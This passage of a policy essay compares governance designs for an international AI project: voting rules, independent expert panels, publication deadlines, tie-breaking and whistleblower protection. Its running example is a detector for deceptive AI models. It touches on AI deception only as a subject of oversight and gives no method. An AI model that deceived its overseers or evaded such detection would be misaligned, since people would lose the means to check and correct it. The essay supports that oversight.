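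The voting rule matters at least as much as who has a seat, as MIRI's two versions show. The council in the version from If Anyone Builds It would have 15 members with one vote each, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and only ten members would have to attend, so six votes could be enough to carry one. No single country could control that council, whereas in the later version either of two countries could block any decision.

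A veto favours secrecy if the members must agree to release a paper, and openness if they must agree to withhold one.

**Independent experts.** The argument over the deception detector is mostly about facts: how well it works on other companies' models, how much a rival would save, and how soon the rival would have found the method anyway. Governments would need advice on these questions. Independent experts could run the tests themselves, and they would have no budget or national reputation to protect.

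Independent experts to settle these disputes would be hard to find. MIRI's researchers estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and suggest that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development. Many of the people qualified to judge a joint project's best work would be its former employees, future employees or competitors. The experts could declare their interests and step aside from some cases, but excluding everyone with a connection might leave nobody qualified.

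Who appoints the experts also matters. In the European plan, the Director of Research would choose the panels that advise each programme, so the panels would be poorly placed to judge a dispute with the leadership. Members of the Mission Alignment Board would propose their own successors, and the governments would approve them. That would protect the board from a sudden political purge, but after a few rounds of appointments its members might all think alike.

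An outside regulator with no part in the project has little reason to hide the project's failures. It can also build expertise and consistent rules over many cases, and in most democracies people can challenge its decisions in court. These are considerable advantages over a committee that meets only in a crisis.

MIRI's researchers use American nuclear secrecy as a precedent, but it is a less encouraging one. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, including a private citizen, and stayed secret unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided that it was safe to publish. The Commission also ran the American weapons programme, so it was deciding whether its own work should stay secret.

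In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, and the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy was constitutional. Courts can restrain a regulator, but they are slow, and other people may discover the secret before a case is decided.

A panel of independent experts chosen jointly by the members seems the best of the four options for a paper that advances both safety and capabilities, because the questions are technical and the managers have too much at stake. Governments could keep the power to overturn the panel's decisions by a large majority. The leadership should be free to send an urgent warning without asking anyone.

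### Deadlines, ties, refusals and dissent

Nearly all of the proposals lack a deadline for deciding whether to publish, so even a good panel could hold a paper indefinitely. The treaty from If Anyone Builds It sets a deadline for reviewing training runs. Developers would report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in advance, and a run would count as approved if the agency didn't respond within 30 days. The agency could extend the period as often as it liked by giving notice, but governments could appeal against excessive delay.

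A joint project could automatically publish test results and incident reports after 30 days unless the reviewers gave a reason to withhold them. Automatic release would be reckless for new training methods, because a dangerous paper might get out while the reviewers were busy with others. For methods, a missed deadline could instead send the decision to the next body up, such as the member governments. Under both rules, reviewers could no longer block a paper by failing to act on it.

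In CERN for AI, a representative of the European Commission might break ties. In Intelsat for AGI, a tie on an ordinary decision would be impossible if the United States held 52% of the votes. MIRI's later version keeps the existing rule when the council can't agree, while the earlier one allows 24 hours to reach a consensus on a change and then calls a vote, in which a tie means rejection. Both of MIRI's rules are about changing a treaty, which is a different question from whether a divided body should publish a disputed paper.

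What happens after a tied vote should depend on the kind of finding. If the vote is over an accident report or a failed safety test, the project should remove details that would help an attacker and then publish, because such reports usually do little to spread capabilities. A tie over a method that makes models much cheaper or more powerful should delay publication until a second vote on a fixed date. Without a rule, a tie would probably lead to secrecy, since the project would already have the paper.

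None of the designs requires a record of refusals. For each paper it withheld, the project could note the date, the type of finding, the reason and each reviewer's vote. An auditor could then check whether papers that embarrassed the managers were more likely to fail the review. Reviewers could also use the record to find withheld papers to reconsider. For example, if a university independently published the deception detector a year later, the project would have no reason to keep its own version secret.

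Auditors would need access to the withheld papers, but intelligence-sharing practices could prevent it. Governments that share intelligence commonly follow a "third party rule", which bars the recipient from passing information on without the supplying country's permission. MIRI's researchers note that this can exclude even oversight bodies, and they suggest that the Research Controls division might adapt intelligence agencies' methods for separating and protecting information. If a joint project also copied the third party rule, a member that had supplied data for a disputed experiment could stop the reviewers from seeing the results. The founding treaty should give reviewers access regardless of who supplied the data.

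Scientists also need a safe way to object. The draft agreement would protect them much better than MAGIC would. It would cancel any non-disclosure agreement that stopped people from reporting violations to the coalition or a member state, provide confidential channels for their reports, and offer asylum to them and their families. It would also protect people who report other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. A scientist might argue that suppressing an important safety technique is such an activity, but would be taking a big personal risk on an untested interpretation. A joint project could remove this doubt by explicitly protecting anyone who takes a disputed refusal to the independent panel.

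A government that loses a vote has fewer options. Under the draft agreement, the council could invite other states to its debates and give them sensitive information, but those states would have no right to attend. The original Intelsat's binding arbitration would be a better model. A joint project could also let the losing side publish a short dissent, as judges do, giving the type of finding and the reasons for releasing it but omitting the technical details. In the case of the detector, outsiders would learn that the project had a way to catch deceptive models and had voted to keep it. They couldn't build the detector from that, but their governments could ask for it.
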